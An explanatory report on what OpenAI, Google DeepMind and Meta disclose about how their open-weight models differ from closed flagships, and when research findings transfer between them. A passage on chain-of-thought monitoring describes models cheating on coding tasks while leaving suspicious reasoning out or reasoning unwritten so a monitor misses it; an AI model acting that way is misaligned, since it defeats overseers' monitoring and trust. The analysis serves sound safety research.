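# What Developers Disclose About How Their Open Models Differ from Their Closed Flagships

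## Open siblings, closed flagships and the documents that describe them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all publish open-weight models, but they also sell access to stronger, closed models, whose parameters they do not release. Each company's flagship, the strongest model it generally offers at a given date, is closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, citing a Bloomberg story, reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang attributed Meta's approach to security and performance. According to the article, Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology but wants to keep offering good open alternatives.

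An open sibling is an open-weight model that shares a developer and part of its development with a closed model. The two may share a recipe, training data, a teacher model, or just the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads. The counterpart is the specific version of the closed model that the sibling is compared with. Outsiders can examine the sibling directly, but they often want to know about the counterpart. Only the developer fully knows how similar the two are, so everyone else depends on what it chooses to publish.

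### What is in the file, and how it got there

Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a neural network uses to turn its input into its output. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion of them for the larger of the two open models, in a 60.8 GiB file that fits on a single 80GB graphics card. Anyone with that file can inspect every intermediate value in a computation, change any weight, and keep using the model whatever OpenAI later decides. A customer of a closed model sends text to a server and gets text back.

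Many current models, including gpt-oss, are mixtures of experts. They consist largely of parallel sub-networks, and a router picks a few of these to process each token (a word or piece of a word). In gpt-oss-120b, it picks 4 out of 128. A dense model, by contrast, uses all its parameters for every token. Developers therefore quote two sizes for a mixture-of-experts model, the total parameters and the "active" parameters used for each token. For gpt-oss-120b, these are 116.8 billion and 5.1 billion.

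Pre-training is the first stage of training and usually uses most of the compute. The model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. OpenAI says it trained gpt-oss on "trillions of tokens" with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and that the larger model's training run took 2.1 million H100-hours. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but has not yet learned to behave like an assistant.

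Post-training is everything after that. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good behaviour and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for outputs that score well. Refusals, tone and tool use come largely from this stage, so two models with the same pre-training can behave quite differently.

Distillation trains a student model, which can be far smaller than its teacher, to reproduce the teacher's outputs or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The probabilities carry more information than the text alone because they also show which other tokens were likely.

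A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. All the open models discussed below can produce one, but the controls differ. Users of gpt-oss choose between low, medium and high effort, users of Gemma 4 can turn thinking on, and users of Muse Glimmer can turn it up or down but not off. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b without tools scores 50.4% at low effort and 92.5% at high effort, so a finding about the model is incomplete without the effort level.

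### Four kinds of kinship

People use "open version" loosely for several relationships that license very different inferences.

The most direct relationship between an open model and a closed flagship is distillation, in which the open model is the student and the flagship is the teacher. Meta's model card for *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF* on Hugging Face, a model-hosting site, describes a 30-billion-parameter model "distilled from Muse Spark", the company's much stronger closed model. Some of the teacher's behaviour passes to the student through training, which is a good reason to expect some resemblance. But readers can't tell from this which behaviours carried over, and the student may have a different architecture and plenty of training data of its own.

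A developer can also make a smaller model with a recipe similar to its flagship's. The two models may then resemble each other because they share methods, even if neither was used to make the other. Google's *Gemma 4*, which announces the current generation of its open models, describes the family as "built from the same world-class research and technology as Gemini 3", and Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page uses nearly the same wording for Gemma as a whole. That description would fit almost any two models from one laboratory. OpenAI is more specific about gpt-oss, which it post-trained with "similar CoT RL techniques as OpenAI o3", meaning similar reinforcement learning on chains of thought to that used for o3, a closed reasoning model of the time. This identifies a training stage and a related model, but not how similar the techniques were.

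A third possibility is that the developer releases a former flagship. Meta did something close to this on 15 October 2026, when it released what it calls "the open-weight version of Muse Spark" in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). PyTorch, whose tools developers can use to train the model further, gives the version number in the headline of its post *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). LLM Reference, a third-party catalogue and not a strong source, dates the closed release of 1.2 to 5 August, about ten weeks earlier. By October Meta had also launched Muse Wonder, which TechCentral.ie describes as a more advanced system that stays proprietary. Meta's developer site, *Muse Spark 1.3*, puts the newer version first but still lists 1.2, so "retired" would be too strong a word for the older model.

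Muse Spark Open should be the closest of the open models to its closed counterpart, but the two aren't quite the same. Meta says the open version has "additional safety post-training", because open weights carry risks of their own. Findings about how the open model represents facts would probably still apply to the closed one, but findings about when it refuses requests might not.

The weakest tie between an open model and a closed flagship is a shared developer and brand. One example is gpt-oss and GPT-6.2 Astra, which was OpenAI's top model as of 18 November 2026, Japanese time, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI*. The gpt-oss card dates from August 2025, fifteen months before Astra, and the closed models OpenAI links to the making of gpt-oss are GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Gpt-oss and Astra may well share a tokenizer or some data, but nobody can learn that from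 the card, so on its evidence gpt-oss doesn't count as an open sibling of Astra. The pair is still worth listing because anyone who tests gpt-oss and writes about "OpenAI's models" is implicitly comparing the two.

How an open model is related to a closed one also depends on which closed model it is compared with. gpt-oss is a relative by recipe of o3 but only a namesake of the GPT-6 line. An open model's weights stay fixed after release while the developer keeps replacing the flagship, so any open sibling drifts towards being a namesake unless somebody documents what carried over. The categories can also overlap, since a developer could distill a flagship into a smaller model that also follows the flagship's recipe.

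### Who relies on the kinship

Most researchers who study an open sibling would rather study the flagship but can't. Interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a network, needs the internal activations, and a text-only connection to a server does not provide them. Training experiments need to change the weights, for example by training a model on a narrow bad habit to see what else changes. Developers sell limited fine-tuning of some closed models, but they set the terms and don't show the resulting weights.

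Comparing a model before and after post-training requires access to the base model. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) reports results for base and post-trained versions of several Gemma models, from the 2.3-billion-parameter Gemma 4 to the 31-billion-parameter one, along with Llama models from Meta. Nobody outside Google could make the same comparison for Gemini, because Google has not released its weights.

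Cost is another reason a lot of work will presumably keep using smaller open models that are less closely related to the flagships. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) estimates that one 80GB H100 is enough to fine-tune Muse Glimmer with LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added parameters, and that eight are enough for supervised fine-tuning of the whole model. Eight are usually too few for full reinforcement learning. A university group can manage LoRA and perhaps full supervised fine-tuning. Muse Spark Open is the open model nearest to a recent flagship, but it is also the one the fewest people can afford to experiment on. According to Meta, just running it on the desktop takes two Apple Mac Studios with up to 512 GB of memory each.

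An open model's relationship to its developer's closed flagship matters when a researcher makes a transfer claim, which holds that something found in one model is also true of another. Somebody who only wants to know whether Gemma 4 is safe to put on a phone can just test Gemma 4. Developers also make transfer claims, sometimes from the flagship to the open sibling rather than the other way around.

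### Model card, system card, technical report

Most of the evidence about how an open model is related to its developer's closed flagship is in documents called model cards, system cards or technical reports. A model card describes the model itself, including its intended uses, test scores and failures. A system card describes a product in operation, which includes the model and whatever the company has added around it, such as input and output filters, monitoring and the power to close an account. A technical report is closer to a research paper and mainly covers how the developer built the model. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), for instance, lists how many chips Google DeepMind used to pre-train each size of Gemma (10,240 for the largest) and describes how the attention layers alternate.

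OpenAI has published system cards for its closed models, but it calls the gpt-oss document a model card because the gpt-oss models will run inside many different systems, "created and maintained by a wide range of stakeholders", who will make their own decisions about safety. OpenAI says some of them will have to build extra safeguards to replicate the protections around the models it serves itself. It also says that it can't add mitigations or revoke access once the weights are released.

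The distinction between a model and a deployed system is easy to forget. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may have declined, or a separate filter may have caught the request before the model's answer reached anyone. The two can look identical from outside. If a researcher downloads an open sibling and finds it easier to misuse than the company's chatbot, the models themselves may differ, or the open one may only lack the chatbot's filters.

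The same ambiguity can appear within a single document. For common uses such as chatbots, Meta evaluated systems with safeguards that filter Muse Glimmer's inputs and outputs. For specific capabilities, it built tests that target weaknesses in the model itself. Someone who downloads only the weights gets the model without the safeguards used in the first set of evaluations. Meta therefore recommends deploying it with additional guardrails.

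The documents' titles are at best a rough guide to their contents. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss gives the number of attention heads per layer, which one might expect in a technical report, and Google DeepMind's technical report has a section on safety policy. Anyone looking for a particular fact about a sibling has to search all of a developer's documents, including the launch announcement. For Gemma 4, the connection to Gemini 3 is in the announcement, while the shared tokenizer is in the report.

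### The cases

Most of the evidence comes from the gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer releases. Muse Spark Open is a late addition. The last column of the table lists the closed models that each developer has itself linked to the development of its open model.

| Open sibling | Release | Sizes (parameters) | Closed relatives the developer names |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 5 August 2025 | 20.9B (3.6B active); 116.8B (5.1B active) | o3 for post-training; GPT-4o and o4-mini for the tokenizer; GPT-4o for a data filter |
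| Gemma 4 (Google DeepMind) | Weights from April 2026; report July 2026 | 2.3B and 4.5B "effective"; 12B; 26B (3.8B active); 31B | Gemini 3 for "research and technology"; Gemini for the tokenizer |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | 10 August 2026 | 30B | Muse Spark as teacher |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 15 October 2026 | 816B (42B active) | Muse Spark, of which it is the open-weight version |

The "effective" sizes of the two smallest Gemma 4 models exclude large lookup tables; with these included, the models have 5 and 8 billion parameters. Google released four sizes in April, and *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced the fifth on 3 June. The technical report came out in July, so anyone working with the first four models had the weights but no report for about three months.

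OpenAI seems to have released no new open-weight model this autumn. The release index on its website lists only closed models between 22 September and 4 November 2026. Even among the 2025 models, gpt-oss has no single obvious closed counterpart, because OpenAI took the data filter from GPT-4o and modelled the post-training on o3. Anyone who wants to apply a finding about gpt-oss to a closed model first has to decide which of these models they mean.

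## When a claim of transfer can be checked

A transfer claim is often a single sentence: researchers tested the open model, and the flagship probably behaves the same way. Written out in full, it has four steps.

1. Researchers found property P in the open sibling under conditions K.
2. The sibling and the flagship differ only in the respects on a given list.
3. Together, those differences change P by no more than a stated amount.
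4. So P holds of the flagship under conditions K, to within that amount.

The first three steps are premises, which this report calls the finding, the list and the bound. If an open model refuses 81% of a set of harmful requests, and the listed differences together can move that rate by at most 5 points, then the flagship refuses between 76% and 86% of them. The bound must cover the combined effect of the differences because they can interact. Two changes that each shift the rate by 2 points on their own might shift it by 10 when a developer makes both.

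Most transfer claims are arguments from analogy. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes arguments in which two things are alike in certain known respects and one has a further feature, so the other probably has it too. One of its examples is Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets may be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis. According to the entry, nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for when such inferences are valid. It is the same kind of argument to say that a finding about an open model applies to the flagship because both have the same developer, research and tokenizer. That may be a good reason to test the flagship, but it doesn't provide a margin of error.

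The researcher supplies the finding. The developer has to supply the list of differences, because outsiders can discover some by probing a closed model but can't show that they have found them all. To set the bound, someone has to change one of the listed differences and measure how much P changes. The developer can do this with either model, but outsiders can do it only with the open sibling.

Stronger claims also require more information. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, separates three questions about carrying a result to a new population: whether an intervention has any effect there, whether it has the same effect, and how large the effect is after accounting for differences between the populations. Answering questions about size requires much stronger assumptions. For example, it is easy to support the claim that the flagship also refuses some harmful requests,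 but much harder to show that it refuses 81% of them, give or take 5 points.

### Five grades of disclosure

Developers can disclose a fact about a pair of models in varying detail. The examples below use two invented models, an open one called Lark and a closed one called Heron.

| Grade | Invented example | What a reader learns about the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The card has no refusal rate for either model. | Nothing |
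| One-sided statement | "Lark refuses 81% of our harmful prompts." | Heron's rate is somewhere between 81 points lower and 19 points higher |
| Relational statement without values | "Lark refuses harmful prompts at a rate similar to Heron's." | The developer thinks the gap is small |
| Both values | "Lark refuses 81% of our harmful prompts and Heron 2.3 refuses 88%." | 7 points, on the developer's word |
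| Both values, reproducible | "Lark refuses 81% of the 500 attached prompts and Heron 2.3 refuses 88%. Settings and grading script attached." | 7 points, and an outsider can check |

A reader who has only one of two values can't compute the difference between them. The range in the second row exists only because a percentage must lie between 0 and 100, and the developer's statement doesn't narrow it. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, makes the same point about parameters in economics: learning how a variable works in one population supplies only half the information, because it may work differently in the other. In one of the paper's examples, extra tuition helps pupils at one set of schools and harms them at another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs it. Adjusting for the amount of tuition would then make the prediction worse. Reasoning effort could likewise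 raise refusals in one language model and lower them in another, in which case a reader who knew both effort settings still couldn't predict the gap.

One-sided statements are especially weak when they concern architecture, because anyone who downloads an open model can find details such as its number of attention heads. Keynes, as cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, called the known similarities between two things the positive analogy, the known differences the negative analogy, and everything known about only one of them the neutral analogy. One-sided statements add only to the neutral analogy, so a technical report can run to many pages without helping a reader who wants to know about the flagship.

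"Similar" doesn't specify how close two models must be to count as similar. As Khosrowi observes in the 2021 paper, what is similar enough for one purpose may be too different for another. The developer rarely knows the reader's purpose. "Same" is much better, because if a developer says that two models use the same tokenizer, and the open model's tokenizer is in the download, the reader knows which tokenizer both models use.

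Silence is the easiest grade to misread. A developer might not mention a difference because there isn't one, because it seemed unimportant, because it is a trade secret, or because nobody looked. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) describes a notation in which omissions have a definite meaning. Its selection diagrams show which variables affect which others, and the analyst must add a marker wherever the process behind a variable might differ between two populations. An analyst who leaves the marker off is assuming that the process is the same in both, and critics can challenge that assumption. Model cards have no such convention. A developer could create one by stating, for example, "these are all the differences in post-training that we know of", and anyone who later found another difference could then show that the statement was wrong.

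Assuming that an open model matches the flagship wherever the developer discloses no difference also has a perverse result, because the less a developer publishes, the better suited its open models seem for studying its flagship. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews the philosopher Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, which uses the term "simple induction" for assuming that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. People who know less about the two cases have fewer such reasons, so ignorance makes extrapolation easier to justify.

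### What three findings would need

The differences that matter for one finding can be irrelevant to another.

For a refusal rate, the conditions K include the exact requests, the reasoning effort, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) and the rule for counting an answer as a refusal. The claim is most likely to fail because the models differ in safety post-training or in the surrounding system, such as a filter that blocks requests or a system prompt that customers can't see. The number of layers probably matters little by itself.

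The mix of requests can differ as well, and this can be corrected with arithmetic. Suppose an open model refuses 90% of requests about weapons and 10% of requests about medicines. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it refuses 50%. If 5% of the flagship's traffic concerns weapons and 95% medicines, the expected rate there is 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 10%, or 14%. Pearl and Bareinboim use the same kind of reweighting to carry the results of an imaginary medical trial from Los Angeles to New York, where people are older on average:

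effect in New York = sum over age groups of (effect in that group in Los Angeles × that group's share of New York)

The formula is valid only if the effect within each age group is the same in both cities. The equivalent assumption for the two models is that they refuse each category of request equally often. A difference in safety post-training would violate this assumption, and reweighting would not correct for it because reweighting adjusts only for differences in the requests.

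Whether a finding about a direction in the model's activations transfers depends on an almost opposite list of differences between models. While a model processes text, each layer produces a long row of numbers for every token, and a direction is a particular pattern across that row. A researcher might average the rows for harmful requests, subtract the average for harmless ones, and test whether removing the resulting pattern stops the model from refusing. Filters are irrelevant because they sit outside the network. The differences that could prevent transfer are the length of the row, the number of layers, the pre-training data, the post-training and the random initial values of the weights.

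Two models can match in everything a model card normally covers and still differ in their starting weights. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) examined Pythia, a set of small open research models, at four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions with the same architecture and data but different random seeds. He looked for attention heads (components that draw on other tokens in the text) that attend mainly to the previous token. These heads emerged at about the same time in the different versions, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training, but not in the same places. In the smallest models, some versions had them in layer 3 and others in layer 4. The models are tiny, the component is very simple, and Trott measured where the heads attend rather than what they contribute to predictions. Still,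 if the location of such a simple component varies between near-identical models, there is no reason to expect an exact direction to carry over between a sibling and a flagship that a developer trained separately.

So a claim about internals has to specify what carries over. Trott lists five possibilities: components in the two models may do the same job, sit in the same place, emerge at the same point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy the same region in the geometry of the weights or activations. "The flagship also has a direction that controls refusal" is a claim about function and could well hold even if the models differ greatly. "This direction controls refusal in the flagship" is a claim about geometry and probably requires both models to descend from the same pre-trained weights, as Muse Spark Open and the closed Muse Spark 1.2 presumably do.

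For a result on monitoring the chain of thought, imagine that a second model reads the open model's reasoning and catches 90% of the cases in which it cheats on a coding task. Several differences could defeat transfer:

- Reinforcement learning may have penalised suspicious-looking reasoning in one model and not the other, which can teach a model to leave such reasoning out and cheat anyway.
- The developer may show outsiders only a summary of the flagship's reasoning.
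- The flagship may run at a different reasoning effort.
- The flagship may cheat in other ways, which the monitor is worse at recognising.
- The flagship may be able to work out how to cheat without writing the steps down.

The last of these is awkward because a flagship is by definition the stronger model. Disclosure can't remove that difference, so somebody has to measure how much it matters.

Knowing that two models differ in some visible way may not be enough to tell whether a result transfers, either. Suppose the flagship's chains of thought are half as long as the open model's. If the flagship only writes more tersely, the monitor may work just as well, but if it does more of its reasoning without writing it down, the monitor may fail. Pearl and Bareinboim give a similar example in which New Yorkers and Angelenos differ in measured language skills. If the scores differ only because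 New Yorkers learn languages younger, the Los Angeles trial result applies to New York unchanged. If they differ because New Yorkers are older, and age affects how people respond to the treatment, it doesn't. The scores alone can't distinguish the two explanations, so a developer would have to disclose the cause of such a difference as well as its size.

### Hard cases

If a distilled student's answers match its teacher's on every test anyone has run, claims about behaviour on similar requests are well supported, at least for the version of the teacher used in the tests. Claims about internals are not well supported, because different systems can do the same computation in different ways, as Trott notes. If the student's activation vectors have fewer entries than the teacher's, a direction can't be copied from one to the other. Matching outputs also don't show what either model would do after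 further training.

Under the definition used here, two models from the same developer count as sibling and flagship even if they share only a tokenizer. Findings about the tokenizer itself then transfer perfectly, such as how many tokens a Korean sentence takes or where a long number gets split. Findings about how well the model does arithmetic with the split number don't transfer, because that depends on training. Being siblings is therefore weak evidence that a finding transfers. Biologists have the same problem with animal models. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares four extrapolation strategies, including reasoning from evolutionary relatedness, and argues that a strategy is more reliable the more directly it establishes that the mechanisms are similar.

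The third hard case is a developer that updates its flagship on the server without telling anyone. Every transfer claim concerns a particular version of the flagship. If a claim about the August version was true, it remains true after a September version replaces it, but it no longer describes the model customers use, and outsiders can no longer check it by reproducing the disclosed values. Researchers can detect some changes by rerunning a fixed set of prompts each week, but they can't tell from this whether the developer changed the weights, the system prompt or a filter. Publishing a finding can also cause an update, if the developer reads about a weakness in the open model and patches the closed one.

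### Nobody can list every difference

A sceptic can reply that the list of differences is always incomplete. Training a large model involves thousands of decisions, many of which nobody wrote down, and the random seed alone can change where in the model a component ends up. If any unlisted difference could matter, no finding about an open model would apply to a closed one. Pearl and Bareinboim agree that if every variable is marked as possibly different, nothing can be learned about either population from the other.

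The list of differences can leave out any that don't affect P. *Variable selection for transportability* (2019), which deals with medical and public health studies, says that researchers need to account for characteristics that both change the effect of the intervention and differ between the populations. The second step of the argument then becomes "the sibling and the flagship differ in no respect relevant to P except those listed", which is a claim a developer could actually make.

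This mostly works, but someone still has to judge what is relevant. To know that the number of layers doesn't affect refusal rates, somebody must have tested it or have a good theory of refusals, and language model research has few such theories. A judgement of relevance is therefore another assumption, though at least one that people can argue about. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to list threats to their conclusions, which looks prudent, and avoid stating the assumptions under which the conclusions would carry over, which invites criticism. "Our results may not generalise to closed models" is one such threat. Researchers could instead state an assumption, such as "Our results should hold for Heron 2.3 if its reinforcement learning didn't penalise the content of its reasoning", which the developer could confirm or deny in one line.

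### The extrapolator's circle

Even a short list raises a problem that philosophers of science know from animal experiments. To show that a rat is a good model for humans, researchers have to know that the relevant mechanism works the same way in humans, but if they knew that, they would not need to experiment on the rat. LaFollette and Shanks raised this problem in the 1990s, and Steel named it the extrapolator's circle.

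The circle affects the three findings differently. Anyone with an account can send the same 500 prompts to the flagship and count refusals, so estimating its refusal rate rarely requires a transfer claim, unless the target is the model without its filters. Nobody outside the company can look for a direction in the flagship, so outsiders have to rely on a transfer claim, and this is where it is hardest to check. Results on monitoring fall in between, depending on how much of its reasoning the flagship shows. Khosrowi treats the circle as a matter of degree and suggests asking how much the conclusion would change if the original evidence had been different. If a direct test has already put the flagship's refusal rate at 88%, the conclusion hardly changes whether the sibling's rate was 81% or 60%.

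Steel's solution is to compare the two systems only at the stages where they are likely to differ, a method called comparative process tracing. His main example, as Trott's review explains it, concerns aflatoxins, poisons from mould that cause liver cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice. Researchers couldn't deliberately expose people to aflatoxins, so they compared how rats, mice and humans process them. The first phase was similar in all three species, but in the second phase mice neutralised the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model without tracing the whole process in humans. Rats also showed less of the resulting DNA damage than human cells did, which suggested that the effect in rats might be a lower limit for the effect in people.

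One-directional conclusions like that could also be useful for AI models. If the extra safety post-training in Muse Spark Open only adds refusals, the open model's refusal rate is an upper limit on the closed model's rate without its filters. That assumption needs support, because developers also use safety training to reduce needless refusals.

Khosrowi sets out the limits of process tracing in the 2019 paper. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and some had cancer, so the question was what had caused an effect that doctors could observe. Predicting what an untried intervention will do is harder, because there is no data from the target to compare. With language models, someone who wants to explain why a known attack works on the flagship can study its responses, but someone who wants to predict what fine-tuning on a narrow bad habit would do to the flagship may have no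 data from it.

Unlike the biologist, the developer has both models and could run the experiment on the flagship. If it published the result, nobody would need a transfer claim. But it can't anticipate every question, and it will not want to run every outsider's experiment. Disclosing partial information is more practical and can serve many studies at once. For example, if a developer says that it rewarded neither model for the content of its chain of thought, nobody can deduce how much cheating a monitor would catch in the flagship, but the disclosure removes one of the main reasons to doubt that the open model's figure carries over.

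## What reports say about architecture and training data

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta describe the architecture of their open models in detail, but in the same documents they give almost no figures for their closed models. Most of their statements therefore cover only the open models. The exceptions are about tokenizers, a data filter that OpenAI reused, and the distillation of Muse Glimmer.

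The grades in this section cover what a developer says in the open model's own documents. A closed model's card may fill some gaps, but then the reader has to work out which version it describes and whether the developer counted things the same way in both documents.

### Architecture

All three developers use the transformer architecture. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, each of which produces a vector of 2,880 numbers for each token. The smaller gpt-oss-20b has the same vector length but 24 layers, and its router picks 4 experts out of 32 instead of 128. OpenAI also reports that it stores the expert weights in a format called MXFP4, which takes 4.25 bits per weight.

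Readers can check some of these figures against each other. The part of gpt-oss-120b containing the experts has 114.71 billion parameters, which take up about 56.8 GiB at 4.25 bits each. The other 2.12 billion would add about 4 GiB at 16 bits each. The total is roughly 60.7 GiB, close to the 60.8 GiB file size that OpenAI reports.

The closed models can't be checked this way. OpenAI names only GPT-2 and GPT-3 as predecessors for the design of gpt-oss, and both are years older than GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. In the card, it doesn't say how many layers those last three models have, whether they are mixtures of experts, or whether it serves them in a 4-bit format.

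The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes models in five sizes, four of them dense and one a mixture of experts. All but the 12B model use encoders, separate networks that turn images or sound into something a language model can read. Google DeepMind trained the 12B model from scratch to take in image patches and raw audio without encoders. The report's description of the architecture gives no size or layer count for any Gemini model.

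Gemma 4 includes a dense 31B model and a 26B mixture of experts, so researchers can test whether a finding holds in both designs before applying it to Gemini. A finding that holds only in the dense model is a poor basis for a claim about a closed model of unknown design.

*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a technical report by Meta's Muse Glimmer team, is dated 26 October, eleven weeks after the weights were released. It describes a dense model with 52 layers and a hidden size of 6,656. The report is inconsistent about the ratio of attention layers. Its architecture table lists two "local" layers, which draw only on nearby text, before each "global" layer, which draws on all of the text, while the body of the report gives three. The table is probably wrong, because Meta's model card also gives three, and 52 layers divide evenly into groups of four but not groups of three. Anyone can check the ratio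 in the downloaded model, which outsiders could not do for a closed model.

The Muse Glimmer team also explains that it chose a dense design because the model had to fit into 32 GB of memory on a consumer graphics card. The team trained one dense series and two mixture-of-experts series of progressively larger models, and compared how quickly each series improved with more compute. Within the memory limit, the dense design was 2 to 2.5 times as compute-efficient as the mixtures of experts. A server in a data centre doesn't have that limit, and Muse Spark Open is a mixture of experts. The memory limit therefore explains at least one large difference between Muse Glimmer and its teacher's product line, although the team presents the choice as a hardware decision and doesn't compare the design with Muse Spark's.

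Outsiders can compare open models from different companies much more closely than they can compare an open model with its closed relative. In *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, Raschka finds that Muse Glimmer's design is probably most similar to those of Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. He can also quantify differences. For example, Muse Glimmer needs 52 KiB of memory per token of context, while Gemma 4 31B needs 840 KiB. He could say little about Muse Spark, which Meta offered only through its own service when he wrote, except that Muse Glimmer was distilled from it.

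These gaps most weaken claims that the same activation direction works in both models. The gpt-oss card doesn't even state whether o3's activation vectors have 2,880 entries, as gpt-oss's do.

### Tokenizers

The best disclosures are about tokenizers. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with the o200k_harmony tokenizer, which has 201,088 tokens and is available in the company's public TikToken library. OpenAI says that it extends o200k, the tokenizer "used for other OpenAI models such as GPT-4o and OpenAI o4-mini", by adding tokens for a new chat format. This tells readers how both of those closed models split ordinary text. OpenAI doesn't mention o3 here, though it says that gpt-oss's post-training resembles o3's. The phrase "such as" suggests that o3 also uses o200k, but OpenAI doesn't confirm it.

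Google DeepMind says that Gemma 4 uses the same tokenizer as Gemini, with 262,000 entries and numbers split into individual digits. It cites a 2025 report for Gemini without giving a version number, while Google's announcement links Gemma 4 to Gemini 3. All recent Gemini models may well use the same tokenizer, but readers interested in a particular version have to check.

Researchers can check fairly easily whether a closed model uses the same tokenizer as an open one. Developers charge for closed models by the token and generally report the number of tokens in each request. A researcher can send the closed model a few hundred awkward strings, such as long numbers, Korean sentences and badly indented code, and compare the counts with those from the downloaded tokenizer. Matching counts aren't quite proof, but two different tokenizers would be unlikely to agree on every string. Because this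 check is possible, the tokenizer statements for GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini are the only ones in this section that reach the top grade.

Muse Glimmer uses the tokenizer of Llama 4, one of Meta's earlier open models. The tokenizer has 200,000 ordinary tokens and 2,048 special ones, and Meta built the ordinary vocabulary from a mix of 35% code, 35% multilingual text, 15% mathematics and 15% English. Meta doesn't say in its description of the tokenizer whether Muse Spark also uses it. The training method suggests that it does, because Muse Glimmer learned from scores that Muse Spark gave to individual tokens, which is straightforward only if both models divide text in the same way.

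### Compute and token counts

OpenAI says that gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours to train and that gpt-oss-20b needed almost ten times fewer. It describes the quantity of training data only as "trillions of tokens," which could mean 3 trillion or 90 trillion. Readers can't calculate the number from the hours because they don't know how efficiently the chips ran.

Google DeepMind gives chip counts for Gemma 4 but not how long the chips ran. The 31B model's 10,240 TPU v6e chips would add up to about 7.4 million chip-hours over 30 days, or about 22 million over 90 days. The report's pre-training section doesn't give a token count either. It describes pre-training as "similar" to that of Gemma 3, the previous generation, so even exact figures in the Gemma 3 report wouldn't show which ones Google DeepMind kept. Gemma 3 is also an open model, so the comparison doesn't show how Gemma 4's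 pre-training differed from Gemini's.

NVIDIA (2026), which hosts Muse Glimmer on its own site but did not develop it, lists the size of both the text and the image training data as "Undisclosed" on a standard form. This is more informative than leaving the sizes out, because readers know they haven't overlooked the number.

Meta's later report still doesn't give the number of training tokens, but it contains enough information for an estimate. When the team compared dense models with mixtures of experts, it calculated that its compute budget would allow 550 training tokens per parameter for the dense design. That comes to 13.8 trillion tokens for the 25.16 billion parameters in the layers, or 16.3 trillion for all 29.6 billion parameters, including the image encoder. The true figure is probably in that region if Meta followed its plan, which the team doesn't confirm.

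The report also contains a clue to the length of the run. During the last 5% of pre-training, the team saved a copy of the model every 200 steps, 84 copies in all. So the last 5% took about 16,800 steps, and all of pre-training took about 336,000. Each step processes one batch of text, so without the batch size, the step count can't confirm the estimate of 15 trillion tokens. But that estimate would mean batches of about 45 million tokens, which doesn't seem absurd for a company with Meta's hardware.

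None of the three developers gives a corresponding compute or token figure for a closed model in these documents. This omission matters most for claims about a model's knowledge, because if a flagship was trained on five times as much text, it may have learned facts that were absent from the open model's training data.

### Data and filters

Google DeepMind and Meta describe their pre-training data in almost the same words. Both call it a "large-scale, diverse collection" from a range of domains and modalities, and both mention web documents, code and images. Google DeepMind adds audio for three of its models, and Meta adds STEM content and multilingual text. Readers can learn very little about either model from such generic wording, and nothing about how the data compares with Gemini's or Muse Spark's.

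Meta's model card is a little more specific about sources, listing publicly available data, data from third parties and "information from Meta's products and services". OpenAI says it trained gpt-oss on text only. GPT-4o also handles images, so its training data must differ at least in that respect, but readers have to infer this from what the two products can do.

The knowledge cutoffs, after which the training data contains little or nothing, are more precise. They are June 2024 for gpt-oss, January 2025 for Gemma 4 and 4 January 2026 for Muse Glimmer. Comparing cutoffs is an easy way to test whether two models could have had the same pre-training data. If the flagship can accurately describe events from a year after the open model's cutoff, its developer must have trained it on additional data. None of these documents includes the cutoff of a closed counterpart. Outsiders can estimate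 it by asking the flagship about events from successive months, provided that it can't search the web.

OpenAI removed harmful material from the gpt-oss training data, especially dangerous biological knowledge, by "reusing the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o" (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). This link between the two models is important for safety research because someone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing, but it is harder to restore knowledge that the model never acquired.

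OpenAI says it filtered the training data for gpt-oss with filters it had also used for GPT-4o, but its description of the data doesn't say how much the filters removed or how much dangerous material they missed. The same filter can also leave different amounts behind in different collections. A filter that catches 90% of dangerous documents will leave 100 in a collection that started with 1,000 and 1,000 in one that started with 10,000. So a researcher who finds that gpt-oss knows little about some pathogen has a reason to expect something similar of GPT-4o but can't say how similar. The inference is weaker still for o3 and o4-mini, because GPT-4o is the only other model OpenAI mentions in connection with the filters.

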